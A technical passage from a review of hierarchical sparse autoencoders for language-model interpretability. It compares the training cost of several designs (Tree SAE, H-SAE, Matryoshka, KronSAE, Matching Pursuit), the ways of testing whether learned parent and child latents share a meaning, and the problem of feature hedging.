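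Nested prefixes of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents would need only 53% of the encoder multiplications and about half the storage of a forest with the same levels. After training, someone who needs only the broad features could run just the first 2,048 latents, with an eighth of the multiplications needed for all 16,384. This is possible because each latent's value no longer depends on the others. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues train with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch instead of a fixed number for each input, and then replace it with one fixed threshold.

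### Why training time doesn't follow the count

Chips are fastest when they can load a block of weights once and use it for many inputs. A flat encoder does this well because every activation in the batch uses the same matrix. In an H-SAE, each activation needs the projection matrices of its own 32 parents, which are scattered across memory. Copying these matrices separately for each activation would take 589,824 numbers per activation, or 77 GB for a batch of 32,512, even though all the projection matrices together take up only 1.2 GB.

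Grouping the activations by parent avoids the copies, but the program then has to sort the activations, run thousands of small multiplications and put the results back in order. Groups contain about 63 activations on average, but may range from one for a rare parent to thousands for a common one. Sorting and small multiplications may also be why the native-router autoencoder took up to 1.16 times as much chip time as a model that computed 16 times as many latents.

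Uneven use of experts can slow down a Switch SAE. Mudide and colleagues expect large speedups when each expert runs on its own chip, but they didn't measure any. With 16 experts and a batch of 8,192, each chip would ideally process 512 activations. If one expert receives 1,024, the other 15 chips have to wait for it, and the step takes twice as long. Mudide and colleagues tried weights from 0.001 to 100 for the load-balancing loss. Reconstruction was best at 3 but wasn't very sensitive to the weight, so raising it somewhat to even out the load probably wouldn't reduce quality much.

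Muchane and colleagues report that the H-SAE trains slightly faster than their flat baselines, although its hierarchy takes exactly as much computation as the baselines' extra loss against dead latents. They attribute the difference in speed to a simple implementation of the extra loss, which uses much more memory, but they didn't optimize their code or analyse the computation in detail. The amounts of computation would be equal if the loss used 256 dead latents, since adding up 256 decoder vectors takes 589,824 multiplications, the same as the H-SAE's projections. The comparison shows that an H-SAE need not train more slowly than a flat autoencoder with this loss, but it doesn't measure how much time the hierarchy itself takes.

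The H-SAE's bi-orthogonality penalty, which replaces that loss, takes far more computation than the hierarchy. It compares all 16,384 parent encoder vectors with all 16,384 parent decoder vectors, which as written takes $16{,}384^2 \times 2{,}304$, or about 618 billion, multiplications per training step. For a batch of 32,512, the hierarchy needs about 19 billion and the top-level encoder about 1,227 billion. The penalty therefore adds about half as much computation as the encoder, and its comparison matrix takes up another 1.1 GB of memory.

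Most of this cost is avoidable. The penalty needs only the sum of the squared entries of $ED$, which satisfies

$$\|ED\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big((E^\top E)(D D^\top)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The two matrices in parentheses have only 2,304 rows and columns each, and computing them takes about 174 billion multiplications. Subtracting the squared dot product of each parent's own encoder and decoder vectors removes the diagonal of $ED$. The result is the same penalty for 28% of the work, without storing the large matrix.

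The speed at which activations are supplied can also limit training, and when it does, an encoder that needs less computation won't make training faster. Muchane and colleagues saved their activations to disk and found that a machine with eight A100 chips had to read well over 1 GB per second to keep the chips busy. At two bytes per entry, 1 GB holds about 217,000 activations, and their full set of one billion takes up 4.6 TB. Cao and colleagues instead streamed tokens during training, which avoids storing the activations but requires running the language model at the same time. Their Tree SAE with 24,576 latents took less than three hours to train on one A100, but they don't give a time for a flat autoencoder.

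## Testing whether a parent and its child share a meaning

Published trees usually make sense, but they show only a few of the thousands of parent–child pairs. To judge a whole hierarchy, researchers need a score they can compute for every pair. The most common one is activation coverage, but a gated model scores perfectly on it whether or not its parents and children are related in meaning.

### Where activation coverage fails

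For a parent $p$ and a child $c$, activation coverage is

$$\mathrm{coverage}(p,c) = \frac{\sum_x \mathbf{1}[\,z_p(x) > 0 \text{ and } z_c(x) > 0\,]}{\sum_x \mathbf{1}[\,z_c(x) > 0\,]}$$

where the sums run over a large sample of tokens. If "corgi" fires on 200 tokens and "dog" fires on 190 of them, the coverage is 0.95. Researchers usually accept a pair as parent and child if its coverage exceeds a chosen threshold.

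A gate makes the two sums equal, so coverage is 1 even before training, and even when a "corgi" latent is the child of a "vehicle" latent. High coverage in an H-SAE or a Tree SAE therefore shows only that the gate works.

In their evaluation of the H-SAE, Grandien and colleagues found that parents and children consistently fired together, but the parents were typically more specific than their children, which is the reverse of what a hierarchy of general and specific concepts requires. A gated child can't fire on more inputs than its parent, so how often the latents fire can't alone explain this result. One possible explanation is that a parent fires strongly on one narrow concept and weakly on many other inputs, where its children contribute most of the reconstruction.

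Coverage can also be misleading when there is no gate between the two latents. Cao and colleagues examined latent 3098 in a four-layer Tree SAE, the meaningless latent mentioned earlier that fires on 20% of tokens. Its decoder vector points roughly along the direction in which the activations vary most. The ten latents that it covered best all had perfect coverage, but none shared a meaning with it. A latent that fired on a random 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of a typical latent's firings, but by chance it would cover every firing of some rare latents. For a latent with three firings in the sample, the probability of full coverage is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. A search through 24,576 latents for the best-covered children can therefore find many that are covered only by chance.

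This can also happen with a less active parent. The time latent described earlier, latent 1343 in a two-layer Tree SAE, had perfect coverage of three latents that Cao and colleagues examined. Two, including one for "Monday", were special cases of the parent. The third, latent 15275, was the one for party names such as "Republican". It counts as fully covered because the formula doesn't account for how weakly the parent fires. Cao and colleagues found a similar pair in a Matryoshka autoencoder, where the meanings were unrelated but coverage was 0.98.

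### Scoring both decoder vectors

The reconstruction condition excludes such pairs by comparing directions as well as firings. Let $v$ be the true direction of the child's concept and let $d_p$ and $d_c$ be the decoder vectors of the parent and the child, all of length one. The reconstruction score is

$$S_{\mathrm{res}} = \min\big(v \cdot d_c,\; v \cdot d_p\big)$$

Because the score takes the smaller value, both latents have to point towards the child's concept. Suppose the true direction of "corgi" is $(0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$, where the first entry is what all dogs share, the second is what sets corgis apart, and the third is unrelated to dogs. Four possible pairs then score as follows:

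| Parent's decoder vector | Child's decoder vector | $v \cdot d_p$ | $v \cdot d_c$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, $(0, 0, 1)$ | Whole corgi, $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Dog", $(1, 0, 0)$ | Corgi detail only, $(0, 1, 0)$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "Dog", $(1, 0, 0)$ | Whole corgi, $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Whole corgi, $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ | Whole corgi, $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

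The score separates the unrelated parent from the real one, as intended, but a higher score doesn't always mean a better hierarchy. Two copies of the same latent get the highest score, and a dictionary in which the child repeats its parent's direction scores higher than the ideal one, in which "dog" supplies the shared part and the child supplies only the detail.

### Finding the child's true direction

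Nobody knows the true direction $v$ in a language model, so Cao and colleagues estimate it with a linear probe trained to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens. They use the probe's weight vector as $v$. The "true concept" is thus whatever makes the child fire, which may differ from any concept a person would name.

The results matched a reading of the examples. The time latent's decoder vector aligned closely with the probes for its two time-related children, but much less with the probe for party names. The dense latent ranked only among the top 20,000 of the dictionary's 24,576 latents for its ten children.

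It would be cheaper to use the child's encoder vector $e_c$, which already determines when the child fires. Cao and colleagues explain why this doesn't work. When both latents are active, the parent has already supplied any part of the activation that lies along its own direction. A child that responded to that part as well would add it a second time, so training removes it from the child's encoder vector. With $\rho = d_p \cdot d_c$ for the overlap between the decoder vectors, they derive

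$$e_c \approx d_c - \rho\, d_p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_c \cdot d_p \approx \rho - \rho = 0$$

A real parent and an unrelated one would therefore both score about zero. The derivation is loose because its equations fix only how the encoder responds to the child's concept, so other encoder vectors would also satisfy them. Still, it is a plausible explanation for the reported low similarity.

The probe may have a milder version of the same problem. If the corgi detail alone were enough to pick out corgi tokens, a classifier would gain little from the "dog" direction, and a real parent would score poorly. The parent's direction helps more when the detail is hard to detect. A low score could therefore mean that the child is easy to recognise rather than that its parent is wrong.

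### Why coverage is still needed

Searching for parents by direction alone makes different mistakes. When Cao and colleagues ranked the dictionary by similarity to the probe for latent 7487, which represents "Monday", the time latent came third, behind latent 4002. Latent 4002 fires on "Mon" and "Poly", so it seems to represent number prefixes, as in "monologue" and "polygon". Its direction resembles that of "Monday" because the tokens look alike, but Monday is not a kind of prefix. Checking coverage should exclude latent 4002 if it often doesn't fire when the "Monday" latent does.

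Even together, the two conditions don't require the parent to be broader than the child. Two identical "corgi" latents would cover each other completely and have a perfect reconstruction score. Swapping parent and child in the coverage formula would reveal the duplication, because "dog" should often fire without "corgi", whereas identical latents always fire together.

### A test on 100 parents

Cao and colleagues turned the two conditions into a test with four steps:

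1. They sampled 100 parents from the more frequently active half of each dictionary.
2. They listed candidate children for each parent.
3. They trained a probe for each child.
4. They counted a pair as hierarchical if the decoder vectors of both latents were among the five in the dictionary most similar to the probe.

The bar is high, since a random latent has only a 0.02% chance of being among the best five of 24,576.

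In a Tree SAE, the tree lists each parent's children. For models without a tree, the researchers found candidate children using masked cosine similarity (MCS), which compares the activity of two latents over the tokens on which the child fires. They tried four versions, and the one that recorded only whether each latent was active worked best. Because the child is always active on these tokens, this version of MCS equals the square root of the coverage, so it ranks candidates in the same order as coverage does. For Tree SAEs, they used both methods and took the same number of children from each, so a parent with seven children in the tree also got its seven best MCS candidates.

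The comparison included Tree SAEs, TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, and a Matching Pursuit autoencoder, which selects latents one at a time based on what the previous ones left unexplained. Tree SAEs had by far the largest share of hierarchical pairs with either method. Within Tree SAEs, the links in the tree passed slightly more often than the MCS pairs. Tree SAEs also beat Matryoshka autoencoders at widths of about 6,000 and 49,000 latents. Cao and colleagues present the scores only as graphs.

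A separate check on TopK autoencoders suggests that the two conditions usually agree. For each of 100 random parents, the researchers took the 20 children with the highest coverage. At every sparsity level they tried, the higher a child ranked on coverage, the more likely the pair was to pass the test based on directions. Coverage is useful for finding candidate pairs in an ungated model, but it can't confirm them.

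### Whether the test favours the Tree SAE

The test measures what the Tree SAE was designed to do. Its gate guarantees coverage, and its designers argue that its multi-level loss pushes parents towards their children's concepts. The loss could explain much of the Tree SAE's lead over the TopK and Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which lack it. It is a weaker explanation for the lead over Matryoshka autoencoders, which train with the same loss and had matching layer sizes and sparsity. That lead probably comes from the gate, the allocation of children or the separate TopK in each layer.

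The gate still helps the Tree SAE in the MCS comparison, which looks fairer because the same method finds the pairs in every model. Every child in a Tree SAE's tree has a coverage of 1, the highest possible, so it ties for first place in its parent's MCS ranking, and the MCS list and the tree may share many pairs. Cao and colleagues also chose the version of MCS by comparing results on Tree SAEs, and another version might have suited the Matryoshka autoencoders better.

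Taking more children per parent also lowers a model's score, because pairs further down the coverage ranking pass less often. Cao and colleagues matched the number of children within each Tree SAE but don't say how many they took for the other models.

Finally, the outcome for one pair depends on the rest of the dictionary. If an autoencoder has five near-copies of its "Monday" latent, they can fill all five places, and the parent fails even if its own vector is good. The test therefore also penalizes duplication and feature splitting, which are real faults but different from having the wrong parent. Reporting the alignment of parent and child with the probe, along with the ranks, would help to distinguish these faults from a wrong parent.

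The low overlap between siblings in Tree SAEs, under 3%, also doesn't show whether a parent and its child share a meaning, because children unrelated to their parent or to one another would rarely fire together too.

### Checking the feature forest

In the feature-forest SAE, no gate forces a parent to fire when its child does, so coverage is an empirical result. Luo and colleagues report it as the probability that the parent is active given that the child is, averaged over all linked pairs. They also report the reverse probability, that the child is active given that the parent is. As in their other tests, they compare the forest with trees assembled after training from separate autoencoders. Each cell gives the forest's value first and the assembled trees' second, at about 50 active latents per dictionary.

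| Activations | Parent active, given child | Child active, given parent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.752 / 0.651 | 0.403 / 0.331 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.769 / 0.662 | 0.432 / 0.343 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.800 / 0.729 | 0.461 / 0.395 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 / 0.309 | 0.197 / 0.179 |

Joint training raised both probabilities in every case. The improvement also held for denser codes. With about 100 active latents on layer 13, the parent was active for 75% of a child's firings in the forest and 62% in the assembled trees. As with the Hamming distance, the constraint loss made some improvement likely.

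On Qwen3-4B, the forest's Hamming distance was not far from its results on Gemma, yet the average parent was silent for about 65% of its child's firings. The two measures may differ because the probabilities give every pair equal weight, while the Hamming distance depends mostly on latents that fire often. A few well-matched pairs that fire often could keep the distance low even if most of the tree is poorly aligned.

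Luo and colleagues treat a higher probability that a child fires when its parent does as better, but this is true only up to a point. If a parent has two children that never fire together, their probabilities can average at most 0.5, while a child that copies its parent reaches 1. The increase from 0.343 to 0.432 on layer 13 could therefore come from better children or from more copies.

A language-model judge gives more direct evidence about meaning. Luo and colleagues sampled 5,000 pairs and collected 15 text sequences for each latent: the ten on which it fired most strongly, and five drawn at random with a preference for stronger firings. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max read both sets and judged whether one latent's concept was a subset or a more specific version of the other's. It found such a relationship significantly more often in the forest than in the assembled trees, though the paper gives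 the rates only in a graph.

This check has an advantage over the co-activation probabilities, because neither the training loss nor the linking rule uses a description of the texts. It would also probably reject a pair like the time latent and the party names, since the parent's strongest examples would all be about time. However, the judge sees the two latents only as A and B and doesn't have to identify the broader one, so a tree with every link reversed would do equally well. Luo and colleagues also don't report how often the judge accepts two unrelated latents, so the forest's acceptance rate has no baseline. Adding random pairs and asking the judge which latent is broader would fix both problems with little extra work.

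Judges are also hard to validate. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated several standard evaluations on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. For automated interpretability scoring of single latents, he concluded that two single runs should differ by at least 0.016 before anyone relies on the difference. He couldn't check those scores against artificial data with known features, because such features have no meaning for a language model to describe. His audit didn't include a judge for pairs of latents or the test by Cao and colleagues.

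### Artificial data with a known tree

Artificial data comes with a list of the true features and their parents, which no language model can provide. *SynthSAEBench* generates 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features with random, nearly perpendicular directions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with four children per parent and three levels below the root. The other 5,504 belong to no tree. A child feature can occur only with its parent, siblings never occur together, and a child's strength increases with its parent's.

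The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 latents, because real autoencoders are probably also too small for the number of features in a language model. Features higher in the trees are more common, so the 4,096 most frequent features include the top three levels of every tree and part of the fourth, which is enough to test a hierarchy.

Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best. The researchers treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched most closely and computed its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it finds. The best average F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear classifiers trained on the true labels. Matryoshka autoencoders also did best on deeper trees with six levels below the root and two children per parent. Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the activations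 best but recovered the features poorly, so good reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder has learned a good hierarchy.

These scores evaluate only single latents, but the data could also be used to test the links between them. After matching each latent to a true feature, a researcher could count how many of the learned parent–child pairs are also parent and child in the generator. The researcher could also measure how often the test by Cao and colleagues accepts a wrong pair or rejects a right one.

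Such a test would suit some designs better than others. The generator applies the same rule as a gate, and its exclusive siblings match the H-SAE's limit of one child per parent. Failure would therefore be strong evidence against a gated model, but success would provide little evidence that concepts in a language model follow the same rules. The generator also adds a child's direction to its parent's, so the true direction of "corgi" represents only the detail it adds. *SynthSAEBench* compares decoder vectors with these directions and would give the highest score to a child that supplies only that detail. In the earlier example, by contrast, the reconstruction score was higher for a child that repeats its parent. Children in the feature-forest SAE have to represent the whole concept, so they would score lower on this comparison even if they worked as designed.

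Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use a simpler generator to predict when an autoencoder will give up its children altogether. Each child is a shared parent direction plus its own detail of size $\alpha$, and all these directions are perpendicular. If $k$ children are present and each active latent costs $\lambda$, using one latent per child costs $\lambda k$ and reconstructs the activation perfectly. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

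$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three children present and $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.75. Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption, although here the parent replaces its children instead of losing cases to them.

Comparing the two losses directly gave a threshold within 15% of the predicted one in all 30 settings, but this mostly just confirms the algebra. Trained TopK autoencoders are a better test, and they matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had 16 possible children, the autoencoders kept a parent latent together with latents for the details. This is close to the ideal dictionary for dogs and corgis, and it appeared without a gate.

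The researchers then looked for the same pattern in public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small language model, using families of words from WordNet. Their planned measure failed, giving a correlation of $+0.41$ where they had predicted $-0.6$ or lower, which they traced to differences in family size. They developed a new measure, based on how much better the decoder vectors match the parent's direction than the children's, and fixed its definition before testing it on new families. The correlations were $-0.605$ at layer 6 and $-0.914$ at layer 11. When they replaced the true children with words from other families, none of 500 random draws produced correlations as strong.

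However, adding the parent's direction to the language model's activations raised the odds of the parent category by the same amount as adding a child's direction. The effect therefore shows that the directions belong to the right family, but not which one is the parent.

None of these studies tested a gated design. *SynthSAEBench* and Chanin's audit both cover L1-penalized, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues tested TopK, Matryoshka and Archetypal autoencoders, the last of which build each decoder vector as a mixture of training examples. A researcher could easily adapt their random-family control to the H-SAE or the Tree SAE by comparing each child's probe with its assigned parent and with random latents that fire about equally often. If the assigned parents did no better, the tree would have no more meaning than a random one, despite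 its perfect coverage.

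## Comparing the designs with nested-prefix training

A nested-prefix (Matryoshka) autoencoder keeps broad latents firing without a gate, router or record of parents. A hierarchical architecture is worth its extra complexity only if it outperforms one under the same conditions. Few researchers have run that comparison.

### What has to be equal

L0, width, computation and training data all affect the scores, so a fair comparison keeps them equal. For hierarchical designs, L0 and width have to include both parents and children.

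Even at equal L0, comparing reconstruction alone favours autoencoders with more absorption, because absorption frees active latents for other uses. Reconstruction should therefore be judged together with absorption. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, with equal width, L0 and training data, the Matryoshka autoencoders that best recovered the true features reconstructed the activations poorly.

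Most papers on hierarchical designs, including those by Muchane and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues, leave out the nested-prefix baseline. Grandien and colleagues included Matryoshka autoencoders, but they were examining the hierarchies rather than testing what the gate adds to a nested loss. The paper that introduced the Tree SAE comes closer to that test, as does one that introduced a design in which each latent depends on two gates.

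### The Tree SAE against Matryoshka autoencoders

Cao and colleagues trained all their main models on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with the same width (24,576 latents), training text, batch size, learning rate and optimizer. They compared Tree SAEs with Matryoshka autoencoders, training two-layer and four-layer versions of each and using the same layer sizes for both designs. A Matryoshka layer consists of the latents that one prefix adds to the previous one.

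They also matched sparsity layer by layer. Each cell in the table lists the average number of active latents per layer, starting with the broadest. The Tree SAE's numbers are limits set in advance.

| Latents | L0 | Matryoshka, two layers | Tree SAE, two layers | Matryoshka, four layers | Tree SAE, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 8 | 5.80, 2.20 | 6, 2 | 5.25, 0.41, 0.89, 1.45 | 5, 1, 1, 1 |
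| 24,576 | 32 | 26.11, 5.89 | 26, 6 | 20.68, 4.71, 3.79, 2.82 | 21, 5, 4, 2 |
| 24,576 | 48 | 39.70, 8.30 | 40, 8 | 32.22, 6.87, 5.20, 3.71 | 32, 7, 5, 4 |
| 24,576 | 64 | 53.01, 10.99 | 53, 11 | 43.41, 9.02, 6.33, 5.24 | 44, 9, 6, 5 |
| 24,576 | 80 | 68.51, 10.49 | 69, 11 | 55.94, 10.79, 7.51, 5.76 | 56, 11, 7, 6 |
| 49,152 | 64 | 55.94, 8.06 | 55, 9 | 51.30, 3.37, 5.22, 4.11 | 51, 4, 5, 4 |

The match is close at 24,576 latents but much looser in the smallest four-layer models, where the Tree SAE can use one layer-2 latent on every token, while the Matryoshka autoencoder uses 0.41 on average.

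Cao and colleagues compare the designs on five measures. They use the first-letter task for both absorption and splitting, and count a letter as split if adding another latent to a classifier for it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Composition means that one latent represents a combination, such as "red triangle", instead of separate latents representing "red" and "triangle". To detect it, they average the similarity between each decoder vector and its nearest neighbour over the dictionary. They reason that latents for combinations share concepts. They scored interpretability on 200 random latents per model and reconstruction on 128,000 tokens.

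They present the results as graphs and describe them as follows. The last column is for the Matching Pursuit autoencoder.

| Measure | Tree SAE compared with Matryoshka | Matching Pursuit compared with TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | About equal | Much worse |
| Absorption | About equal | Much worse |
| Composition | Slightly worse | Worse |
| Interpretability | About equal | Worse, especially at high L0 |
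| Reconstruction | Clearly better | Better (the best of all the models) |

The Tree SAE and the Matryoshka autoencoder both beat the TopK autoencoder on splitting, absorption and composition, the faults that hierarchical designs are meant to fix. The gate brought no visible improvement over the Matryoshka autoencoder on these faults. TopK did about as well as the other two on interpretability, except at an L0 of 80, where it was slightly worse. The Tree SAE's advantages were better reconstruction and, on Cao and colleagues' own test, many more related parent–child pairs.

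The composition score may slightly overstate composition in the Tree SAE because it counts similarity between a proper parent and child as a sign of composition. For example, if "dog" points along $(1, 0)$ and "corgi" along $(0.8, 0.6)$, their similarity is 0.8. But parents and children in the Tree SAE are close to perpendicular on average, so there is little evidence that this explains its slightly worse score.

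At 6,144 latents, the smallest size tested, the Tree SAE beat the Matryoshka autoencoder on splitting, absorption and interpretability, and by a wide margin on composition. At 49,152, the largest, the two were about equal, except that the four-layer Tree SAE was slightly less interpretable. The gate therefore probably adds little on these measures in a large dictionary, although Cao and colleagues conclude that the Tree SAE scales better. The gain at 6,144 is also uncertain, because sparsity was matched most loosely at that size and Cao and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs. *SynthSAEBench* warns that SAEBench scores, which use similar tests, vary substantially from run to run.

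### What the comparison isolates

Since both designs train with the same nested loss, the differences must come from the gate, the reallocation of dead children, the separate TopK for each layer or the treatment of dead latents.

The last of these may matter most for reconstruction. In the TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, the extra loss trains dead latents anywhere in the dictionary. Cao and colleagues restricted it to layer 1 in the Tree SAE because this improved reconstruction, but they didn't make the same adjustment to the baselines.

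This could explain why the Tree SAE reconstructed better than the TopK autoencoder, which is surprising because neither the nested loss nor the gate should improve reconstruction by itself. The nested loss trains the model for several goals at once, and the gate can only switch latents off. Training a Matryoshka autoencoder with the extra loss restricted to its first prefix would show how much of the lead comes from that setting.

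A cleaner test of the gate would put every latent of a Tree SAE directly beneath the root. No latent's parent would then restrict it, and the model would become a Matryoshka autoencoder with a separate TopK per layer. If the ordinary Tree SAE still did better, the difference would come from the gate and the reallocation.

### Two gates for every latent

Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, built a different gated design, the KronSAE, and tested it with and without nested prefixes. They divide the dictionary into groups called heads. In each head, the encoder computes $m$ values $u_i$ and $n$ values $v_j$, called pre-latents, and every pair of them produces one latent:

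$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases} \sqrt{u_i v_j} & \text{if } u_i > 0 \text{ and } v_j > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $u_i = 0.9$ and $v_j = 0.4$, the latent's value is 0.6. If either number is negative, the latent is zero. TopK then selects among the latents as usual. With 16,384 latents and $m = n = 4$, there are 1,024 heads, and the encoder computes 8,192 pre-latents instead of 16,384 latents, which halves its computation.

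Kurochkin and colleagues measured absorption on Gemma 2 2B at L0 values from 8 to 64, with 16,384 latents in every model. KronSAEs tended to have less absorption than the TopK autoencoder and a similar amount of splitting. They also replaced a Matryoshka autoencoder's encoder with the KronSAE encoder. Reconstruction stayed about the same, and interpretability scores matched or exceeded the ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder's when $m$ was at least 2. This suggests that a gate and a nested loss can work together, although the paper reports the scores only in graphs.

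However, a pre-latent is a weak parent. It has no decoder vector, so it adds nothing to the reconstruction, and the nested loss doesn't train it to represent a broad concept by itself. Kurochkin and colleagues found pre-latents much harder to interpret than the latents they control, and some responded to several distinct things.

The gates also don't make one readable latent depend on another. If "dog" and "corgi" are both ordinary latents in one head, sharing $u_1$ but using different $v_j$, "corgi" can still fire without "dog" and absorb it. Kurochkin and colleagues suggest that the gates reduce absorption by limiting when latents can fire, but halving the number of independent encoder vectors could also affect absorption. A control with equally few encoder vectors but no AND rule would help separate the two effects.

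### Choosing latents one after another

The Matching Pursuit autoencoder is designed to capture hierarchy through its encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (*From Flat to Hierarchical*, 2025) start from Park and colleagues' finding that a broad concept is perpendicular to the details beneath it, while details at the same level may overlap. They wanted an encoder that finds the broad concept first and then looks for details in what remains.

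The model has no separate encoder vectors. Starting with the whole activation as the remainder $r$, it repeats three steps:

1. Take the dot product of $r$ with every decoder vector and choose the latent with the largest result.
2. Add that dot product to the latent's value.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution from $r$.

Because the decoder vectors have length one, the new remainder is perpendicular to the vector just chosen. For example, suppose the activation is $(0.9,\ 0,\ 0.4)$ and there are three decoder vectors, "dog" at $(1, 0, 0)$, "pet" at $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and a corgi detail at $(0, 0, 1)$. Their dot products with the activation are 0.9, 0.72 and 0.4. At $k = 2$, a TopK autoencoder whose encoder vectors equal its decoder vectors would keep "dog" and "pet". It would count their shared direction twice and miss the detail, giving a squared error of 0.68. Matching Pursuit chooses "dog"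 first, which leaves $(0,\ 0,\ 0.4)$. The dot product with "pet" is now zero, so it chooses the detail next and the error falls to zero.

Each further step reduces the error or leaves it unchanged, so a user can choose the number of active latents after training. Costa and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders sometimes reconstructed worse when given more active latents than they had trained with. Encoding in steps takes more computation, however. A direct implementation with 32 active latents compares the remainder with the whole dictionary 32 times, so two autoencoders with the same L0 and width can need different amounts of computation.

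In Costa and colleagues' artificial test, 20 concepts formed a shallow tree of 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Ordinary autoencoders absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka autoencoder kept the levels separate but gave siblings decoder vectors that pointed partly away from each other. Only Matching Pursuit recovered the relations both within and between levels, as long as siblings didn't overlap too much. It also reconstructed the activations of four image models better than the other autoencoders at the same sparsity.

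In Cao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, Matching Pursuit again reconstructed best, but it had far more absorption and splitting than the TopK autoencoder. One likely reason is that the procedure doesn't discourage absorption. If the dictionary contains a vector for the whole of "corgi" at $(0.8, 0.6)$, that vector has the largest dot product with a corgi activation pointing the same way, so Matching Pursuit picks it before "dog". Training with a limited number of selection steps also favours such combined vectors, since each saves a step.

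*SynthSAEBench* suggests another reason. Matching Pursuit can fit the remainder by using slight accidental overlaps between the benchmark's thousands of true features, without learning the features. A test with 20 concepts is less likely to reveal this problem.

Cao and colleagues' composition score compares vectors across the whole dictionary, so it penalizes Matching Pursuit dictionaries for overlap even between vectors that are never active together. Costa and colleagues found that these dictionaries contain more overlapping vectors overall than those of other autoencoders, but that the vectors active on the same input overlap less. They didn't present the design as generally superior. They warn that it may suit flat or categorical concepts poorly, and that choosing the best latent at each step doesn't guarantee the best final set.

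### Latents with several parents

Someone using a flat nested dictionary has to find the parents after training. Counting pairs of active latents takes little compute, because 32 active latents form only 496 pairs per token. Someone still has to check which pairs are related in meaning, but the recorded links of a gated model need the same check.

In return, the flat dictionary lets a latent have several parents. A "puppy" latent, for example, would belong under both "dog" and "young animal", neither of which is a kind of the other. Searches for parents by co-activation often find such latents, including the one with three parents in *When Trees Are Not Enough*.

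A strict tree has to put "puppy" beneath either "dog" or "young animal". If the parent is "dog", the gate ensures that "dog" fires on puppies but does nothing for "young animal". "Puppy" can then absorb the "young animal" direction, and only the nested loss discourages this. The model could instead learn two copies of "puppy", one beneath each parent, but both may fire on the same text and take up two places. In a flat nested dictionary, "young animal" and "dog" are equally protected from absorption if both come before a prefix boundary and "puppy" comes after it. An analyst can record both links, or keep only the stronger one if a tree is easier to read.

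*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that flat nested training keeps early latents general and useful but doesn't guarantee that the same latents reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level. A tree found in one dictionary may therefore be missing from another. Recording the tree during training wouldn't solve this, since reallocation also depends on which latents die in a particular run.

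### Feature hedging

The nested loss has a more basic problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features. In this hedging, one feature has no latent, and part of it ends up in the other feature's latent. Absorption differs in that both features have latents, but the broad feature's latent stops firing in some cases.

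Their simplest example has two perpendicular features, "dog" and a corgi detail that occurs only with it, but a single latent. "Dog" occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with the detail in 10%. Let the latent's vector make an angle $\theta$ with "dog", leaning towards the detail, and let it serve as both encoder and decoder vector. The expected squared error is

$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

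A pure "dog" latent, with $\theta = 0$, has an error of 0.10. The error is lowest, about 0.07, at $\theta \approx 17°$, where the vector contains 0.30 parts corgi detail per part "dog". This mixed latent reconstructs ordinary dogs slightly worse and corgis much better. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the mixing, because corgi detail appears only with "dog", so including it doesn't make the latent fire more often.

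Correlation is enough to cause hedging, even without a hierarchy. If two features are negatively correlated and only one has a latent, that latent also learns a negative component of the other feature. If they are positively correlated, a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent the mixing. The autoencoder learned these correlated pairs correctly when it had a latent for each feature.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. They trained an unextended copy on the same tokens, then checked whether the old decoder vectors had shifted more along the directions of the new latents than along 64 random directions. Such a shift means the old latents had been representing part of the new features. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far greater at 4,096 latents and below than in wider autoencoders, but it remained above zero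 at 65,536. In one case, adding a latent for style sheets in web pages removed its direction mainly from a latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link such files.

The short prefixes of a Matryoshka autoencoder act as narrow autoencoders, so nested training reduces absorption but increases hedging. Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem in their theoretical work. They needed an extra assumption to show that a prefix with one latent learns the parent's direction, because the average activation in their artificial data also contains every child's detail.

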